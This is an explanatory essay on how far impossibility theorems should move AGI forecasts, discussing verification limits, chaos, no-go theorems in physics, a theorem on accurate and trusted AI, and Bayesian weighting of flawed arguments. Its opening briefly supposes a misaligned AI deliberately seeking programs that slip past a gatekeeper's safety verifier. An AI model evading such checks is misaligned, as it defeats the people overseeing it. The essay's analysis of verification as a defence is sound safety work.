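This is only partly reassuring, because programs made of random instructions differ from those an AI would write, and a misaligned AI might deliberately look for a program the test can't catch. The gatekeeper's best defence is to refuse anything it can't prove safe. Linux already treats small extension programs this way, running them only if a verifier can prove them safe. An adversary can't get past a sound verifier by writing a confusing program, because the verifier will reject it.

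This policy excludes some useful programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules must leave out a safe program about as long as the rules. If a rule covers only a program's first million steps, a checker can always get the right answer by running those steps, but no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program.

### Building AI so that people can check it

Despite their result, Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from parts with proven properties and designing it so that it always halts. One pass through a neural network always ends, but an agent that runs the network in a loop might not, so they suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps.

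If an AI always halts and takes inputs of a fixed length, somebody could in principle check every input. This is impossible in practice, since even a 1,000-bit input (about 125 characters) has 2^1000 possible values. Melo and colleagues suggest a more practical method, which is to run the judge function on every output and replace any that fails with a harmless one. Every output then passes, but the method still depends on the judge function being correct. They acknowledge that halting doesn't make an AI aligned and that writing the judge function is the main difficulty. An agent could also do a lot of harm before it halted.

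In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building AGI that provably meets requirements people specify, and they expected AI to do much of the proving. In a comment on the LessWrong post *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, Omohundro answered the halting-problem objection by saying that "we don't need to verify general software", because engineers can design systems for verification. He also passed on a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which was too cautious if anything.

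AI has since made it much easier to prove properties of ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and its partner Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, but the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

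These proofs don't contradict Rice's theorem, because each is about one particular program, and Claude couldn't find proofs for some others. They show that the test programs won't crash, access memory wrongly or fail their built-in checks. They assume the program does one thing at a time and that a mathematical model of the processor and operating system is accurate. The libraries may still have other bugs, such as ones that give wrong answers without crashing.

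The assumptions behind a proof can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for each line of the kernel. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model that the proof relied on.

These results fall far short of a proof that a language model is aligned. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He also stresses the gap between a specification and the real world. Programmers can define a crash exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of alignment. These are serious reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove an advanced AI safe, and they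 don't depend on Rice's theorem. But they concern only proof, so they don't show that an AI is unsafe or that other evidence about its behaviour is worthless.

### Chaos limits prediction more than influence

Some limits would bind any agent, however intelligent. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small errors in measuring its starting point grow exponentially. In a simple example, each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so 0.7 doubles to 1.4 and becomes 0.4. Any error in the starting number also doubles at each step. Someone who knows the number to within a thousandth will lose track of it after about ten steps, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Knowing it to within a millionth allows about twenty steps, and to within a billionth about thirty.

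In general, if errors grow in proportion to e^(λt), the time for which predictions stay useful is

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

where δ is the error at the start and Δ is the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. This time is the predictability horizon. Making measurements a thousand times better adds the same fixed amount to it every time, so even enormous improvements extend it slowly.

The weather may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement extends forecasts by less than the last. Meteorologists usually estimate, from models and observations, that day-to-day weather can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead, but no theorem establishes this limit.

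An agent that can act as well as observe needs to predict only as far as its next correction. Suppose an agent wants the number in the example to keep alternating between 1/3 and 2/3. At every step it measures the number to within 0.001 and nudges it back towards the target. This leaves an error of at most 0.001, which doubles to at most 0.002 before the next nudge. The agent can therefore keep the number alternating forever with nudges no larger than 0.003, although it could not predict an uncontrolled number more than about ten steps ahead. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a general method of this kind in 1990.

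In a lecture on weather prediction around 1950, which Gwern cites in Freeman Dyson's paraphrase, John von Neumann said he expected people to predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Nobody controls the weather today, because that would take very detailed measurements and a way to make the right small changes in time. An agent's influence therefore has limits too, but they depend on its sensors, speed and access to the world, which it may be able to improve a great deal.

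Chaos is a sound objection to stories in which a superintelligent AI plans every event years in advance, but a much weaker one to the claim that an AI could gain power. People build companies and win wars by watching what happens and adjusting, without predicting every event. Many broad patterns also stay predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but it will probably be warmer than in January.

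The same limit applies to people trying to make AI safe. They can't calculate all the distant consequences of an AI's actions, so nobody could check in advance that it meets a requirement never to cause harm, even indirectly. Requirements about the actions themselves are easier to check. Pérez-Acle suggests rules that a program can satisfy by doing something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

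## Questions to ask of a limit result before using it in a forecast

Forecasters need a way to test an impossibility argument without waiting decades for the outcome. Physicists have had the same problem with no-go theorems. In the best-known case, they accepted a weak premise for more than thirty years because the mathematics around it was correct.

### Von Neumann's proof and the theory it missed

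Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probability of each possible result of a measurement. Einstein and some other physicists suspected that the theory was incomplete and that further facts about each particle, called hidden variables, fixed the result in advance. John von Neumann's 1932 book on quantum mechanics contained a proof that seemed to rule out such variables.

Bell (1982), in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave*, used a simple example to show where the argument fails. When physicists measure an electron's spin along any direction, the result is always +½ or −½. Let X and Y be the results along two perpendicular directions, and D the result along the diagonal between them. According to quantum mechanics, the averages of these results satisfy D = (X + Y)/√2. Von Neumann assumed that this equation would also hold for the averages within any group of particles that share the same hidden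 variables. But if hidden variables fix every result, all the particles in such a group give the same one, so the average is the result itself. The equation then becomes

±½ = (±½ ± ½)/√2

The right-hand side can only be 0 or about ±0.71, so no hidden variables can satisfy the equation. The mistake is assuming that each particle's results must obey it. Nobody can measure X, Y and D on the same particle at once, so only the averages over all the particles have to obey the equation.

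In 1952 David Bohm published a working theory of the kind that von Neumann's proof had supposedly ruled out. It developed an idea Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1927. In this theory, every particle always has a definite position, a wave guides its motion, and the predictions match those of ordinary quantum mechanics for particles much slower than light. As a student, Bell had learned about von Neumann's proof from a book by Max Born, because the original was available only in German. Born wrote that von Neumann's work left no room for hidden variables, and Bell put the question aside until he "saw the impossible done" in Bohm's papers.

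The mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann had already found the gap in 1935. *Hidden Variables* (2024) quotes her objection that without the assumption about averages "the proof of indeterminism collapses". According to *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014), physicists completely ignored her. Two of them still described von Neumann's answer as "rather decisive" in 1963, eleven years after Bohm's counterexample. Bell published his own account of the gap in 1966.

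Scholars still disagree about how much von Neumann got wrong. Dennis Dieks argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) that the proof is valid, and that von Neumann claimed to exclude only hidden variables that fit the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics. Mermin and Schack reply in *Homer nodded* (2018) that von Neumann overlooked an assumption he could have dropped without damaging quantum mechanics. On either reading, the proof didn't rule out Bohm's theory, and the physicists who cited it against all hidden variables relied on an unproved premise.

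### Which part has to give way

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, describes such theorems as contradictions between a goal, some assumptions about the world, the mathematics that represents them, and the framework used for the proof. Researchers have to give up at least one of these, but the theorem doesn't show which. People tend to give up the goal because it is the only part that nobody has achieved yet. Dardashti thinks this is often a mistake, and that no-go theorems are at first "best understood as go theorems", because they list what a researcher could try changing.

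The main example is a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967. Physicists had hoped to unite the symmetries of space and time with the symmetries that relate one kind of particle to another. Coleman and Mandula proved that the two could exist side by side but could not combine in any deeper way, and most work towards that goal stopped. In the early 1970s three groups combined them in what physicists now call supersymmetry, using a broader kind of algebra than the theorem assumed. Mathematicians had described this kind of algebra in the 1950s. None of the groups had set out to get round the theorem, and their first papers didn't mention it. Experiments have found no sign of supersymmetry in nature, but physicists had taken the theorem to mean that no such theory could exist.

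Dardashti also warns that a theorem against one goal may not apply to a similar, easier one. Bell's 1964 theorem shows that no theory with local hidden variables can reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. In a local theory, an action in one place can't instantly affect a result somewhere else. But an ordinary computer can simulate those predictions, because a simulation doesn't have to be a local theory of the world.

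Some no-go results do close off a line of research. *no go theorems* (Lipton, 2013) gives the examples of perpetual-motion machines, which thermodynamics rules out, and communication faster than light, which relativity rules out. Vervoort (2017) sums up Bell's theorem as "local hidden-variable theories are impossible", and experiments have repeatedly agreed with quantum mechanics where it conflicts with those theories. The main way around the theorem is to suppose that the hidden variables are correlated in advance with the experimenters' choice of what to measure, which few physicists believe. Bell ended his 1982 paper by suggesting that impossibility proofs prove "lack of imagination", but even he thought the proofs about locality still mattered.

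These results are stronger because people have tested their premises independently and looked hard for alternatives. Inventors tried for centuries to build perpetual-motion machines. Dardashti accepts that each failed alternative makes it more reasonable to conclude that the goal is impossible. So a forecaster should ask whether the proof is correct and how well the other premises have stood up to testing.

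### The questions in order

A forecaster can answer the first questions in the list by comparing the theorem's definitions with a real system. The later ones require more knowledge of the field.

1. *Does the theorem cover the whole system, or only one component?* Developers combine models with memory, tools and repeated runs, and a limit on one part need not limit the whole. For example, the bounds on a single pass through a transformer no longer apply once the model can write out intermediate steps.

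2. *Does the real task need exact, worst-case or error-free performance?* Perfection is easier to define than competence, so many theorems rule out only perfection. Gold's learner had to identify a language exactly from any text a hostile teacher chose, which no child has to do.

3. *Does the proof use anything specific to the task?* To find out, replace the task with one that machines already do and see whether the proof still works. If it does, Guerzhoy gives three possible explanations: the formal definitions don't capture the real claim, the proof contains a mistake, or somebody managed the task even though it is intractable. The last is seldom plausible, as with the photographs in ImageNet that van Rooij and colleagues' proof would have made unlearnable.

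4. *Would it rule out people too?* An argument that AI can't match people has to depend on a difference between them. Perfect play at Go on boards of every size is out of reach for both, so its difficulty never gave human players an advantage.

5. *Which assumptions are unproved?* These include both mathematical conjectures and the linking premise. It is worth checking how much of the conclusion would survive if each one were false, since even the 3SUM hypothesis failed after decades in which it looked safe.

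6. *At what size does the bound start to matter?* A growth rate describes what happens as inputs become very large, so a forecaster has to put in real numbers. Sikka and Sikka's theorem fails this check, since it also covers tasks that need far fewer steps than a small model takes just to read the prompt.

7. *What is the cheapest change that escapes the theorem, and does anyone already make it?* If a small change is enough, engineers will probably find it, as they did when they added hidden units to perceptrons. If developers already make the change, the theorem describes a machine that nobody uses.

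An unfavourable answer identifies a premise that the argument still needs, which another argument can sometimes supply. It doesn't refute the theorem. Bell's advice helps with all seven questions: "Always test your general reasoning against simple models." His spin example needs only one electron, and Guerzhoy's test of telling bright images from dark ones is just as simple.

### A theorem about accurate, trusted AI

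A recent theorem by Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California is a good test of the list, because its mathematics is sound and its conclusion seems to be about both AI's abilities and its safety. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider any AI system that either answers a question or responds "don't know". They define three properties:

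- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust the system if they all assume that it is accurate. They may have a proof of this, or test results, or no good reason at all.
- The system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person can give a provably correct solution.

The theorem is that no system has all three properties. It holds for checking whether programs halt, for planning, and for determining whether a path connects two points in a network. The paper's first version used "safe" and "AGI" where the current one uses "accurate" and "human-level reasoning". Replacing "safe" with "accurate" helps, because an AI can do a lot of harm without giving a wrong answer.

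One of the proofs adapts Turing's argument about the halting problem.

1. Let A be an AI system that reads a program and answers "halts", "runs forever" or "don't know". Write a program Q that asks A about Q itself. If A answers "runs forever", Q stops. If A gives any other answer, Q goes into an endless loop.
2. If A answered "runs forever", Q would stop, so the answer would be wrong. If A answered "halts", Q would loop, so that would be wrong too. An accurate system must therefore answer "don't know" or never finish.
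3. In both cases Q runs forever.
4. Anybody who trusts A can follow these steps and conclude that Q runs forever. A person has therefore solved a problem that A can't solve.

This resembles Lucas's argument. The usual objection to that argument is that a person would first have to know that the machine is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this objection by making that knowledge an explicit assumption, which they call trust. They say their aim differs from Lucas's and Penrose's because their result concerns only systems that are accurate and trusted.

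### How the theorem does on each question

The theorem covers whole systems. A can be an agent with memory and tools, or a team of agents, as long as someone could write the whole system as a program for Q to call. Letting A use randomness doesn't avoid the limit. This makes the theorem stronger than a bound on one pass through a network.

The theorem does much worse on the standard of success, because a system loses its claim to human-level reasoning if it fails on a single problem that some person can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They also prove a version with a looser standard of accuracy, in which the probability that A answers "halts" only has to be within 0.25 of the true probability that the program halts. Even then, some program halts at least 99% of the time, but A always abstains on it. This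 version still requires A to meet the standard on every program, so the theorem does not rule out a system that is right about 99.9% of the programs people write and wrong about a few strange ones.

The proof uses nothing specific to intelligence. It works just as well if A is a simple tool that recognises a few kinds of endless loop and answers "don't know" to everything else. It doesn't rule out anything machines have already done, because nobody has built a system with all three properties. But the definition of human-level reasoning can exclude machines that already outperform people. Panigrahy and Sharan compare it to chess, and note that leading chess programs still misjudge some positions that human experts find fairly easy. By their definition, those programs haven't reached human level at chess, although they beat every human champion.

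People face the same limit. Suppose a machine stops if Alice, a careful logician, declares that it will run forever, and otherwise keeps running. If Alice is never wrong, she can't make that declaration, so the machine runs forever. Bob, who trusts Alice, can say so. Alice therefore fails to solve a problem that another person can, and by the same definition she lacks human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior, and the example shows why the theorem couldn't support that conclusion.

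The proof doesn't rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. But using it in a forecast requires the unproved premise that a useful, reliable AI must be accurate and human-level in exactly the senses the proof uses. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim this. They write that systems may combine all three properties under looser definitions that would still be useful in many applications.

The theorem doesn't depend on inputs becoming very large. One version concerns whether a program halts within T steps. For any T, there is a program that an accurate system can't classify without running for almost T steps, though a person who trusts the system can classify it with a short proof. When T is a trillion, the system has to do far more work than the person. But such a program has to call the AI for a verdict on the program's own behavior and then do the opposite. Programs that call AI models are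 already common, but one like this would seldom arise unless somebody built it on purpose.

The easiest way around the limit is to use a second system, A′, that assumes that the first system, A, is accurate. A′ can solve Q for the same reason that a person can. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that A′ will have an unsolvable program of its own, but this is also true of every person. A could also answer "if I am accurate, Q runs forever". This counts as abstaining under the theorem, yet it gives users everything their own proof would, because that proof also assumes that A is accurate. Developers already use one model to check another, and language models can already give conditional answers. Most developers also give up perfect accuracy, since every leading model makes mistakes.

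The theorem therefore shows only that no AI can be free of all error, have users who assume this, and also solve every problem those users can. That is a good reason to distrust a company that promises such a system. It has no bearing on when AI will do most human work, or on whether an AI that is nearly always right can be safe enough to use.

### What a result that passes would look like

A limit result that met all these criteria would apply to any system people could build, including its tools and helpers. It would limit ordinary performance on ordinary cases of practical size. Its proof would depend on something particular to the task, and its premises would be proved or as well tested as the conservation of energy. A serious search would have found no easy way around it.

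The limits that come closest to ruling out a task for every AI concern missing information and physical law. If somebody shuffles a pack of cards fairly and nobody sees the order, no AI can name the top card more than once in 52 tries on average. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so no AI on Earth can steer a rover there around an obstacle that appears a second before impact. Even in these cases, the conclusion has to match the limit exactly. The signal delay doesn't prevent an AI from steering a rover on Mars, because engineers can put the software on the rover, and NASA already does.

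These limits apply to people as well, so they can show that some things are out of AI's reach but not that AI will stay behind people. Showing that AI will stay behind would require a proof, based on a real difference between machines and people, that machines can't do a task people actually do. Nobody has proved such a theorem. Penrose proposed a difference, hypothesizing that the brain uses an uncomputable physical process, but this is a claim about physics that experiments would have to settle.

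## How far a limit result should move a probability

Once forecasters know which premises an impossibility argument needs, they can decide how much it should change their probability. The theorem itself should change it very little. Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability, compares how likely the evidence would be in each possible future. Gödel's theorems are true whether AGI arrives in 2028 or never, so they give no reason to expect one outcome more than the other.

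The premises linking a limit result to AGI are claims about the world, so they can be true in one future and false in another. For example, early AGI would be much less likely if every useful task required perfect answers on the hardest inputs than if good answers on typical inputs were enough. Forecasters should therefore base changes to their timelines on evidence for or against these premises.

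### A formula for arguments that may be flawed

Let q be the probability that every linking premise holds. Let p₀ be the forecast if at least one premise fails, and p₁ the forecast if they all hold. The overall forecast is then

p = (1 − q)·p₀ + q·p₁

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the same formula to criticise safety reports on physics experiments. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even a report that calls an event impossible shows only that, if its argument is sound, the event has zero probability.

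Suppose a forecaster would give AGI a 60% chance within ten years if the argument's premises fail and 5% if they all hold. The 5% allows for AI that meets the definition of AGI without doing what the theorem forbids. If q, the probability that all the premises hold, is 5%, the forecast is about 57%, barely below 60%. A better argument might have five premises, each 80% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the forecast falls to about 42%. The forecaster should therefore lower the forecast by about 18 percentage points, even though at least one premise is probably false.

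Landgrebe and Smith, among others, conclude that AGI will never arrive. To lower the probability of AGI from 60% to below 1%, a forecaster needs a q above 98%, even if p₁ is zero. If the argument has five independent premises, the forecaster needs to be about 99.7% sure of each one.

The formula lowers p₀ by q × (p₀ − p₁), so even an argument with unquestionable premises changes nothing if p₁ is as high as p₀. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat impossibility results as predictions and ask which futures they exclude. In one of their examples, Bruce Edmonds used the No Free Lunch theorems to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. An algorithm could still beat every human in every situation that a human would ever meet, so although the argument seems to rule out AI, it has "barely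 put any constraints on the future". Another example is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle concluded that a program could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything, which, even if true, doesn't limit what AI can do.

A new proof can matter when an argument depends on an open conjecture. Suppose the conjecture has a 50% chance of being true and the only linking premise has a 10% chance, so q is 5%. A proof raises q to 10% and lowers the forecast by less than three points. A refutation, like that of the 3SUM hypothesis, reduces q to zero.

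Evidence about the linking premises can have a larger effect. In the argument with five premises, suppose AI now does something that had a 50% chance of happening if at least one premise was false but only a 5% chance if all five were true. By Bayes' rule, q falls from 33% to about 5%, and the forecast goes back up from 42% to 57%. It should probably go higher, because an impressive achievement is usually a reason to raise p₀ as well.

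### Dependence, double counting and false precision

Multiplying the five probabilities is correct only if the premises are independent. If the premises always hold or fail together, q is 80% and the forecast is 16%. If they rarely all hold at once, q could be close to zero and the forecast close to 60%. Each premise has an 80% probability in both cases, so the forecaster can't estimate q well without considering how the premises are related.

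Premises about AI often share a cause. For example, whether researchers find a better training method and whether they find a better network design both depend on how inventive they are. The safer procedure is to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones hold. If the first is 80% likely and each of the other four is then 95% likely, q is about 65% and the forecast is about 24%.

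Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail: its background theory, the model it applies to the case, and the calculations. A failure in one can cause a failure in another, as in their example of Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't allow for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet, so the gap in the theory also left a gap in his model. In an impossibility argument, the linking premises correspond to the model and the proof corresponds to the calculations. The proof is usually the most reliable part, especially if a computer has checked it.

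The result also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the argument. Ten independent premises at 80% give a q of 11% and a forecast of 54%, compared with 42% for five. Someone who dislikes an argument can make it look weak by splitting its premises into smaller ones without raising the probability of each.

Counting the same doubt more than once moves a forecast too far. Suppose five impossibility arguments each have a 10% chance of being sound. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 41%, and the forecast falls from 60% to 37%. But if they all depend on the same doubtful premise, such as the assumption that the hardest inputs are representative of ordinary ones, that chance is still only about 10%. The five together should then lower the forecast to about 55%, little more than one argument would.

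Independent arguments for the same conclusion do strengthen it. Ord and colleagues give the example of a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The study's first argument was that such a black hole would quickly decay. If it didn't decay, it would probably keep its electric charge, and natural collisions would already have shown that charged black holes are harmless. If that was wrong too, similar black holes would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the case in which the previous one fails. Few impossibility arguments about AI support one another in this way.

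A forecaster can also double count when choosing p₀. The 60% may come from a survey of experts who already knew the argument and had lowered their forecasts because of it. Using that figure as p₀ subtracts the same doubt again. The correct p₀ is the higher forecast those experts would give if they were sure that a premise of the argument was false.

Finally, the inputs are guesses. If the five premises are each 70% likely instead of 80%, the forecast is 51%, and if they are each 90% likely, it is 28%. A forecaster who arrives at 42% has learned only that the answer is probably between a quarter and a half. Experience won't improve the guesses much, because p₀ and p₁ are forecasts for two different worlds, and only one of them will ever exist. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but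 lists conditional forecasts like these among the remaining challenges.

### Bars and delays

A forecaster who sets p₁ at 5% is treating the limit as one that stops every method. Most limit results cover only one kind of machine or one way of using it. If their premises hold, they cause a delay until somebody finds another method.

A forecaster can account for a five-year delay by taking p₁ from the forecast for a date five years earlier. Suppose that without the limit, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving within 5 years, 60% within 10, 70% within 15 and 75% within 20. The delay lowers the chance of arrival within 10 years to 40%. The table compares a bar with a five-year delay when q is 33%.

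| AGI within | Without the limit | 33% chance of a bar | 33% chance of a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 60% | 42% | 53% |
| 15 years | 70% | 49% | 67% |
| 20 years | 75% | 52% | 73% |

A limit on one method delays an AI capability, which lowers its probability less for later dates, whereas a limit on all methods rules the capability out and lowers its probability more for later dates. A forecaster who mistakes a limit on one method for a limit on all of them will therefore be most wrong in long-run forecasts.

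The length of a delay depends on what people need to overcome it. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish grind, hard work that is fairly sure to succeed, from insight, a new idea that nobody can schedule. Engineers can estimate roughly how long it will take to build a larger computer. Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight. They asked how anyone could predict when it would be solved, and Alpöge and Claude proved it twelve years later.

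Past cases give some idea of how long people took to get around a limit or to achieve what an impossibility argument had ruled out.

| Limit or argument | What people lacked | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Good translation needs everyday knowledge (1960) | Models that pick up such knowledge from text | About 60 years |
| Single-layer perceptrons (1969) | A good way to train hidden layers | 17 years |
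| Finding the lowest-energy protein fold is NP-complete (1998) | A good enough predictor for natural proteins | 22 years |
| Finding proofs is inherently difficult (2024) | More capable models | 2 years |
| Finding four evenly spaced numbers is hard (October 2026) | A new combination of algebraic methods | About a month |
| One pass through a transformer (2023) | Nothing, as models already wrote out their steps | None |
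| An agent's computation depends on its prompt (2025) | Nothing, as models already reasoned at length | None |

These figures don't measure how much each limit delayed progress. AlphaFold 2 needed large neural networks and decades of protein data, and biologists would have had to wait for both even if nobody had proved the theorem. The figures also depend on the end point chosen. Horning found a theoretical way round Gold's theorem within two years, but about fifty years passed before language models could write fluent English.

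The table also leaves out limits that nobody has got round yet, so an average of its figures would be too low. For example, the Orthogonal Vectors hypothesis has not been refuted and may never be. The two cases with no lag are the most useful for forecasting because a forecaster could have recognised them immediately by checking what developers were already doing.

Future delays may be shorter because AI can now help look for workarounds. Fischer, for example, used ChatGPT and Claude to refute the assumption about evenly spaced numbers within weeks. But that was a mathematical problem with a checkable answer. Limits that require building new hardware or collecting years of data might take as long to overcome as before.

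### Why failed claims are easier to find

The famous impossibility claims about AI are not a random sample, so the failure of most of them doesn't by itself justify giving every new claim a very low q. People enjoy retelling how an expert declared something impossible and was soon proved wrong, but they seldom tell stories about limits that held. For example, no compression program can shrink every file, because there are fewer short files than long ones and two files would end up with the same compressed version. Engineers learn this rule and design around it instead of trying to break it.

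Suppose that 20 of 100 claims failed, and that people still talk about 15 of those failures but only four of the 80 claims that held. Somebody who knows only those 19 cases will think that 79% of the claims failed, when the true figure is 20%.

Another bias would remain even if people remembered everything. A claim that machines will never do something can fail at any time, but waiting can't confirm it, so unless somebody proves exactly that claim, the only settled cases will be failures. A fairer test is whether the claim held for a chosen period. Bar-Hillel's view of automatic translation held for fifty years, while Minsky and Papert's doubts about deeper networks still looked reasonable after ten years but not after twenty.

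Few of these claims came with a time period or a probability, so scoring them takes a lot of judgement. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes the same problem with other long-range forecasts. Many are too vague to judge, few include a confidence level, and there is usually no simple baseline for comparison.

Forecasters should compare a new impossibility argument with past claims that a theorem would prevent useful AI. Those claims have often failed, even though theorems hardly ever do, which is a reason to start with a fairly low q. The record is too small and selective to show how low, so evidence about the argument's particular premises should count for more.

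### Past optimism counts too

The people who expected rapid progress also made large mistakes. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought ten carefully chosen people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as using language, forming concepts and having machines improve themselves. This forecast was wildly wrong, though Armstrong and colleagues judge that it was sound by the standards of the time. The four proposers were leading experts, they divided the problem into sensible parts, and computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do.

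In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI to alchemy. He correctly predicted that the optimism would fade, and he saw that ambiguity and context would make language hard for machines. But he also suggested that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and he didn't foresee that researchers would find new methods. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an outside observer at the time would have had good reasons to trust the experts over Dreyfus, and would have been wrong to do so. Dreyfus's mistake was to treat difficulties that delayed progress as a permanent limit.

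Forecasts with dates were no better, judging by the 95 predictions of human-level AI, made between 1950 and 2012, that Armstrong and colleagues examined. Excluding predicted dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

Past failures of impossibility claims are a reason to lower q, and past excessive optimism is a reason to lower p₀. The correction to p₀ can easily be larger. If q is 5%, an impossibility argument lowers a forecast of 60% by three points, to 57%. If past optimism also persuades the forecaster to reduce p₀ from 60% to 40%, the forecast falls another 19 points, to 38%.

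p₀ probably no longer needs this correction. Muehlhauser (2016) studied past AI forecasts partly because people often told him that the field had a history of hype and that current forecasts should allow for it. But anyone who made a large allowance for hype in 2024 would have done badly. In a survey that December, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and AI did so in September 2026.

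Todd (2026) scores that survey and other forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Over 18 months, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts were also too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027, and blames part of the error on expecting a recent speed-up to fade.

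Forecasters are sometimes poor judges of their own records. Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to assess predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 for 2009. The volunteers rated the predictions true or weakly true 42% of the time, while one review that Kurzweil commissioned counted 102 of 108 as correct. Todd's scoring includes Todd's own forecasts, but a benchmark score is hard to interpret generously, and most of Todd's misses were embarrassing.

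Eighteen months is also a short period, and some forecasts for it predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Recent experience is therefore a good reason not to discount forecasts of AI's abilities just because people were too optimistic in the 1950s, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly those abilities will change the economy.

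### What published forecasts leave out

The AI Futures Project has revised its timelines several times in 2026, so its updates show which evidence moves experienced forecasters. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses three ways to estimate when this would happen: METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue.

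The forecasts moved much further in the November update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report on Anthropic influenced them most, and from it they calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

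Their methods include extending trends in AI's judgement about which experiments to run, how much of Anthropic's research AI does, and how much employees think AI speeds up their work. They also use a model of AI speeding up its own development, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate. None of these methods explicitly accounts for a limit result. The closest they come is when they admit in August that perhaps no finite time horizon would be enough for AI to replace a company's programmers. That doubt is about what METR's measurements mean, and it led them to look for others.

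Leaving out limit results changes a forecast little if q is small. With a q of 2%, even a complete bar would lower a 50% forecast by only one point. The project's other errors have been much larger. Under its most aggressive model in August, the speed-up that the project now estimates for November had less than a 4% chance. Reasonable people also read the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

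The formula for flawed arguments applies to these forecasts too. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises a very low probability and lowers a very high one. Suppose extending a trend gives a 90% chance of AGI by some date, but there is a 20% chance the trend will break, which would reduce the chance of AGI by then to 30%. The overall forecast is then 78%. A limit result could be one reason for a trend to break, but so could a shortage of money, chips or electricity, or a decision to slow down. A forecaster should estimate the chance of a break from all of these together, rather than make a separate deduction for each article about a new limit.
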